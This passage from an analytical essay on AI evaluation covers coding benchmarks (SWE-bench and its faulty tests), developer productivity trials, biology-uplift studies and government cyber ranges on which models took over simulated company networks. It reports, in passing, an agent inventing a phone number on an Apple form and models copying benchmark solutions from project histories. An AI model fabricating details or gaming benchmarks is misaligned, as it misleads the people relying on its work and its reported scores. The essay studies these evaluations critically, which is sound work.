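| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Partly met | Seven doctors created the scenarios and the answer key. Three pilot studies with the public led to clearer instructions, but the public didn't help decide what counted as success. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met | Participants wrote their own messages, as they would at home, and the paper's supplement gives the models' settings. But they used a research interface instead of the products that the public uses. |
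| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Partly met | Incomplete messages from real people are very different from exam questions, and the paper compares results on both. All ten scenarios involve common conditions, however, and none deliberately tests rare or unusual cases. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Partly met | Real members of the public used the chatbots, but for invented illnesses, and the trial couldn't measure effects on anyone's health. |
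| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met | Bean and colleagues discuss the stress of real illness, rarer conditions and newer models. They don't estimate how much each would change the results. |

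## Coding benchmarks and the work of software maintainers

SWE-bench looks much more like real work than a medical exam does. Its tasks come from bugs and missing features that people reported in real software, and a model passes a task by writing code that fixes the bug or adds the feature. If looking realistic were enough for a benchmark to predict performance in deployment, SWE-bench should predict it.

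The software comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each project keeps its code and history in a repository. Someone describes a problem in an issue, and a contributor proposes a change to the code, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch, often ask for revisions, and merge it into the code once they are satisfied.

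### From old issues to test scores

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It considered only those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's automated tests. A pull request became a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix was applied and passed afterward. This left 2,294 tasks.

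The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if its patch makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests of existing functions. A pass therefore means the patch works wherever the tests check, but nobody reads the code. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair as SWE-bench Verified. This became the standard version, although Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026).

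By the time Fable 5 came out in June 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One task, for example, is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

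A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 84%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of them. It may have guessed the missing details from the project's conventions or memorized them. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct fixes and others accepted incomplete ones, so the faults could raise or lower a score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the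 projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These faults arise partly because the benchmarks are drawn from real software projects. Contributors and maintainers often settle what an issue means in a long discussion, and they write tests for the one fix they agreed on. The benchmarks include those tests but leave out the discussion.

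### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

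As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They were judging old issues without their usual automated checks, and reviewers differ over what is good enough. An AI patch could be rejected for the same reasons, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68.

METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on nearly 58 of every 100 tasks and that maintainers would have merged the patches for nearly 23. Dividing the second figure by 0.68, the share of human patches that maintainers accepted, raises it to just over 33 and cuts the gap from 35 points to 24. This correction is rough because the sample had only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Maintainers also may not misjudge human and AI patches equally often.

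The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue at all. The benchmark's tests were never meant to measure style, but they were meant to check whether a patch fixes the issue, so a patch that passes without fixing it reveals a gap in the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't work. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose main fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality.

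METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. The study favoured the models in one respect, because maintainers normally require new tests but ignored their absence here.

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the benchmark rejects a patch that a maintainer would accept, and found it on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's count of 82 faulty tasks may be higher partly because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. An unfair test also may not cause this error, since a patch that fails it may have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

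One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects. The maintainers also decided what would make a patch mergeable. Each task took over 40 hours to write. In one task, a model must send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where the function sends its text.

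Scores on FrontierCode are much lower. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The FrontierCode figure is probably for the 50 hardest tasks, on which Opus 4.8 had scored 13.4%. FrontierCode's makers work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They have since released version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The benchmark still gives a patch zero for a fault that a maintainer could have pointed out in one comment, so a low score doesn't mean that the agent would be useless to a team that reviews its work.

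### Timing developers with and without AI

Even a mergeable patch may take a developer more time than it saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, and had strict quality standards.

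Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in average completion time, including any revisions after review:

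S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time tasks took by 24%, while economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. Measured times were instead 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that took 120 minutes without AI, developers expected to need about 91 minutes with it but needed about 143.

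Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's lack of information about unwritten project conventions.

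The trial supports a narrow claim about experienced people working on familiar code with early-2025 tools. A newcomer to a project, or someone starting a small one, might have saved a lot of time. The developers reported their own working times, and 16 people are too few to represent a profession. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools weren't useful in general.

The finding about perception may remain true for longer than the one about speed. After the trial, developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. A company that asks its programmers how much faster AI makes them could therefore conclude that it speeds them up when it actually slows them down.

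### Why METR had to change the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can do much of a task on their own. It recruited 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

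METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

Holding back tasks can hide most of a real benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to 2 hours but doesn't affect the rest. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer submits only one of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six tasks and the total falls from 60 hours to 52, a saving of 13%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, so the result is internally valid, but it doesn't apply to the developer's whole workload.

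Time also became harder to measure, because developers who used several agents at once worked on other things while waiting and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates time savings of 5% to 25% depending on the context, and deliberately explores assumptions that favour large savings.

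Each alternative design that METR is considering has a drawback. Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the tasks might not resemble their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would put off even more developers who dislike working without it. Shorter, better-paid trials may be the best compromise, though they could miss problems that appear months later, such as code that is hard to maintain.

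None of these trials tested the tools of late 2026, and much of the evidence on those tools comes from companies' own accounts. Anthropic quotes the payments firm Stripe as saying that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team over two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such cases are good evidence that AI can now save enormous amounts of time on some jobs, but they don't show the average saving, because companies choose which successes to publicise.

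### Why the results can all be right

A 95% benchmark score, a merge rate well below the test score and a 19% slowdown sound contradictory, but they answer different questions.

| Measure | Tasks | Standard of success | What people do | AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 old issues from 12 projects | Hidden tests pass | Nothing during the attempt | Any model, with 95.0% for one from June 2026 |
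| METR's merge study | 95 of those issues | A maintainer would merge the patch | Review it once | Models from mid-2024 to late 2025 |
| First developer trial | 246 current tasks chosen by developers | Less time to finish the work | Do the task, with AI if allowed | Tools from early 2025 |
| Second developer trial | Over 800 tasks, with some held back | Less time to finish the work | Do the task, often directing agents | Tools from late 2025 and early 2026 |

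Changing only the standard of success can change whether an agent seems to save time. Suppose a developer could do a task in 120 minutes without an agent, and trying an agent first takes 30 minutes of instructing, waiting and checking. If the agent fails, the developer starts from scratch. With the merge study's average test score of 58%, the expected time would be 30 + 0.42 × 120, or about 80 minutes. With the unadjusted merge rate of 23%, it would be 30 + 0.77 × 120, or about 122 minutes. The agent seems to save a third of the developer's time if the test score is used, but none if the merge rate is used. A rejected patch is often partly usable, so the true expected time is probably between these two figures.

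A developer can also help an agent in ways that a benchmark misses, such as by clarifying a vague issue or sending back a messy patch for revision. With this help, many attempts that would fail in a single unaided run might succeed. The benefit depends on how much of the developer's time the help takes.

### One long task, studied closely

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, messy real-world tasks. Each task would take a person days or weeks and often involves live services and real users. People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators study the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score. An evaluation can count as open-world without having all of these features.

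For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in paperwork such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

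People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues blame four of the interventions on Apple's rules or on technical faults outside the agent's control. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which a record of success or failure would have missed. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and Apple approved it anyway. Real reviewers can be as lax as automated tests, so evaluators still need to inspect the work even when they measure a real-world outcome.

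A single success is good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of how often it will happen. An agent with a 5% success rate would still succeed on its first attempt about once in 20 experiments. Comparing agents takes many more runs. Evaluators would need about 80 per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. The submissions would cost only $25 each, so the main obstacle would be the burden on Apple's reviewers, who would receive some 160 apps that nobody wanted. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two practice runs before submission to avoid adding to the review queue.

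Test conditions also change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about automated submissions four weeks before publishing, so Apple may tighten its review, and later agents may find the published account online. Publishing the logs lets others check the analysis, but they still can't repeat the experiment under the original conditions.

Anyone can rerun the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the test is not fully repeatable, because the tasks are easier for a model that was trained on their solutions. A fixed test is therefore most useful for comparing models over a short period, before its solutions get into training data.

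A benchmark can compromise between one long run and hundreds of short ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 tasks, such as rewriting a widely used program in another language, with five attempts per task and up to 20 hours per attempt. This provides some repetition, though a full test of one model could take 3,400 hours of running time.

A cheaper option for a company choosing a coding agent is to adapt METR's merge study. The company could give the agent 50 recent issues from its private code and have its maintainers review the patches, mixed with human-written ones and with all names removed. The merge rate would have a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate two similar agents but narrow enough to reveal a gap like the one METR found. The company could then let the agent revise the rejected patches and record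 how much of the maintainers' time this takes.

### Rating SWE-bench and the developer trial

The SWE-bench ratings apply to SWE-bench Verified as METR used it, and to the claim that a model's score shows what share of real issues it would resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction. The trial ratings apply to the first trial, and to the claim that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers on mature projects they knew well. The trial is rated higher on four of the five questions, but its ratings don't show that current AI tools also slow developers.

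| Question | SWE-bench Verified | First developer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Partly met. Engineers screened the finished tasks, but researchers had already decided that passing tests would count as success. | Partly met. Developers chose the tasks, but METR chose completion time as the measure. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met. METR names the models and the source of the runs, but the agents had one attempt and no reviewer's comments to work from. | Met. Developers used AI as they saw fit, which suits the claim, and the paper describes their tools and training. |
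| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Not met. All the tasks come from the usual set, with no deliberately altered or rare cases. | Partly met. The paper compares results by familiarity and other conditions, but the trial didn't seek out unusual tasks. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Not met. Models worked alone on old issues, and no project used the patches. | Met. Developers did real work on their own projects, and METR measured the effect on their time. |
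| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met. METR measured the effect of replacing maintainers with tests. It lists other differences, such as the lack of revision, without estimating their effects. | Met. The paper explains how less familiar code, smaller projects and better tools could turn the slowdown into a speed-up. |

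## From biology question sets to a trial in a real laboratory

A company can check a coding benchmark by having its own maintainers review an agent's patches, but nobody can ethically watch someone try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Evaluators have to infer the danger from safer tests, many of which are sets of written questions.

One of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the task is to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult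 anything except AI models and colleagues, averaged about 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

The strict scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score 59%. The model still does clearly better than the experts, but it doesn't judge almost three times as many statements correctly.

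### From a score to a threat

Anyone who concludes from the 58% that the model is dangerous is making four inferences, and each could fail:

- From a high score to useful advice. The questions already describe the problem in technical language and list possible answers. A model could do well on them and still give poor advice to someone who describes a problem vaguely. The released product might also refuse to help.
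- From useful advice to a novice who follows it. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, much as people in the medical-advice trial struggled to choose among a chatbot's suggestions.
- From following advice to completing a laboratory task. Some of the work depends on practised hands and eyes, which written advice may not be able to replace.
- From a completed task to a real threat. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials, combine many tasks into one project and avoid detection.

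Forecasters expect much of the effect to disappear between the laboratory and real outbreaks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them what it would mean if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

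Even if novices fail at the bench with a model's help, the model may not be safe for everyone to use. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills and can spot many of the model's mistakes, so the novices' failure is weak evidence of what a biologist could do with it.

### Novices answering questions with AI

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge to answer written questions correctly. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the questions, alternating between having access to AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did coding tasks, each usually under one condition.

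On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average. Across all eight task sets, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

Even on written questions, novices using the models scored lower than the models alone. The scores were 42.2% and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. The benefit of AI also depended on what the control group had. In one virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people with AI scored 53.4% while people without AI scored 58.2%. AI may therefore have helped mostly by finding the right source, but this result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

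### 153 novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

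The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. These tasks represent the kinds of skill needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

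The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | P = 0.025 |

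A P value of 0.059 means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Other results also tended to favor the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

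The participants' behaviour suggests where the AI help fell short. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. For the DNA task, the AI group requested its first materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

### What "no significant difference" means

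The trial didn't detect a benefit on its main outcome, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had little power to detect a smaller difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

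The cell-growing result shows how a real benefit on one task could barely change the share of people who complete all three core tasks. Suppose AI did make people a quarter more likely to succeed at growing cells but didn't affect the other two tasks. If success at each task was independent of success at the others, the share completing all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8%, or roughly one more person in a group of 77.

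The trial is much more informative about large effects. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% range from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) had forecast a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%, which is well above that range. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help novices as much as forecast, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

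*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect without considering the trial's power and precision. It also urges caution about positive findings, recommending a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Neither cell-growing result meets that standard, so both are better described as suggestive.

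### Participants, tasks and settings

Under the trial guidelines, researchers should specify exactly which people a result applies to, including their experience with AI and their knowledge of the field. Researchers should measure both before assigning participants to groups. The guidelines include a warning that short, artificial tasks may not resemble real work. Researchers should also report details of the setting, such as supervision, equipment and the version of the AI system.

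They also provide a template for stating a finding, which for this trial would read roughly as follows. Among Boston-area novices, access to mid-2025 models, compared with the internet alone, changed the completion rate for three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 points (−10 to +7) over eight weeks. Any broader claim, such as one about trained biologists or the models of late 2026, needs more evidence.

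Following the guidelines can make a trial less realistic. They recommend keeping the model version fixed, so that readers know what caused the result. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they were released during the trial, just as real users would have gained access to them. Their result therefore comes from a changing mix of models. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies more accurate.

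Newer models could remove some of the obstacles. Better recommendations of materials would have helped with the DNA task, although they wouldn't give a novice manual skill. More skilled users might also gain more from the same model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience affected how much AI helped people grow cells, but all their participants had very little such experience.

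### Do question sets overstate the risk, or do trials understate it?

Comparing the two studies supports the view that question sets overstate the risk. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on the written questions but produced no detectable rise in the number who completed the core laboratory tasks. Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so weaker models can't explain the contrast. The two groups of novices differed, and only ten participants answered the written questions, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if hands-on skill is a serious obstacle.

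The trial may instead understate what AI could do for a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which seems to count against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people may turn to AI more when they are struggling.

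Time and motivation matter too. Participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, and the AI group's lead on intermediate steps suggests that more of its members might have finished given more time. The participants were mostly students working alone for hourly pay, whereas a real attacker could spend years on the work or belong to a group that includes someone skilled at using AI.

The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, some of their work was simplified, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

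Both readings could be right, because they concern different people. Question sets probably overstate how much a typical novice would gain, while the trial may understate the upper limit for a novice with expert help in using AI. A future trial could test this by adding a third group, in which an AI specialist writes the prompts and the novice does the laboratory work. If that group did much better, the main obstacle would be poor elicitation; otherwise, it would more likely be hands-on skill or the quality of the advice.

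Such trials are rare more because of the time they take than because of the money. This one took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the question sets that developers can run on every new model. That seems the best use of trials. A single trial shows that a model can score high and still give little practical benefit, but only repeated trials can show whether the benefit grows as scores rise.

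### How Anthropic treats the gap

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, which the model easily exceeds. The card treats this as a reason for caution, not as proof of danger. It concludes that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. Because Anthropic can't be sure, it assumes that the model has this ability and applies safeguards accordingly.

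The human exercises with results in the card produced plans and ratings, not laboratory work. In one, five biologists with PhDs each worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists outside the field. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without a model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped.

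Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This is another reason not to apply the novice trial's results to skilled users. The company plans to drop a different automated biology test because it doubts that high scores mean the model's designs would work in practice.

Assuming the worst is sensible when the harm could be catastrophic and the company can relax its safeguards later. But safeguards can block legitimate biologists, and assuming the worst also weakens the incentive to find out more. According to the card, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Independent trials would still be needed to tell whether those safeguards are too strict or not strict enough.

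The approach has continued with later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes the same assumption about known weapons. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use with strong biology safeguards, and let biomedical organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

### Rating the VCT and the laboratory trial

The VCT ratings apply to the test as Anthropic used it for Mythos 5.1, and to the claim that a model's score shows how much it would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. The trial ratings apply to the claim that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase the share of novices who could complete the core tasks. No ethical study could earn "met" for a real application here, because it would have to observe an attempt to cause harm.

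| Question | VCT | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Partly met. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, but there is no sign that novices or specialists in misuse took part. | Met, with a substitution. Virology and biosecurity experts advised on the design, and national security experts stood in for potential attackers. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met. Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards where refusals might lower scores, but ready-made expert questions don't show what a novice would ask. | Met. Novices wrote their own prompts after brief training, which suits the claim, and the paper lists the available models. |
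| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Not met. The score is an average over the usual questions, with no deliberately altered versions. | Partly met. Participants had to work without instructions and choose from a list that included irrelevant materials, but the trial used only one laboratory. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Not met. The model answered isolated questions. | Partly met. Real novices did physical work, but on separate, harmless tasks in a laboratory that the researchers supplied. |
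| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met. Anthropic acknowledges its uncertainty and the limits of automated tests, but doesn't estimate how much of the VCT score would carry over to laboratory work. | Met. The paper discusses the supplied equipment, simplified tasks, newer models and more proficient users, and explains how they limit or could change the result. |

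## Testing hacking ability on simulated networks

Hacking is easier to simulate safely than weapons work, because evaluators can build a company network, called a cyber range, out of ordinary software and let a model attack it. Even a good range differs from a real company's network in many ways, so a reader who learns that a model took over a range still needs to know how each difference affected the result.

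AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

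In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. TechInformed reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

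| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate from 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview might be luck. The average number of steps completed gives more detail. The first version averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Three of the first version's ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

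The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI also said that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

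### A network with defences

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to a takeover, so a model that gets in can't have done so by finding a weakness the designers left for it.

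AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

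In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Headline writers preferred the fastest of its 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that run is a poor guide to how long defenders would usually have to respond.

Zorz also lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. AISI switched off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which AISI said is unusual today. A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

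Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 74%, but only on this network. To learn how the model would do at other companies, evaluators need more networks. AISI has begun to add them. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range.

### Seven differences from a real attack

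The table below compares AISI's ranges with a real company network. "Easier" marks a difference that probably makes the model's task easier than a real attack.

| Difference | What the ranges have | Easier or harder than reality? | What could measure the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Nobody watches the network or responds | Easier | Run the same range with and without a security team, chosen at random for each run |
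| Alarms | The Last Ones has no penalty for setting them off. Zero Energy has automated protection but nobody to alert. | Easier | Record every alert and count how many runs would have succeeded if the first serious one had ended the run |
| Noise | No real users and little clutter from old systems | Unclear: the model has less to search through, but also fewer careless mistakes to take advantage of | Add simulated staff and old software to one copy of the range and compare |
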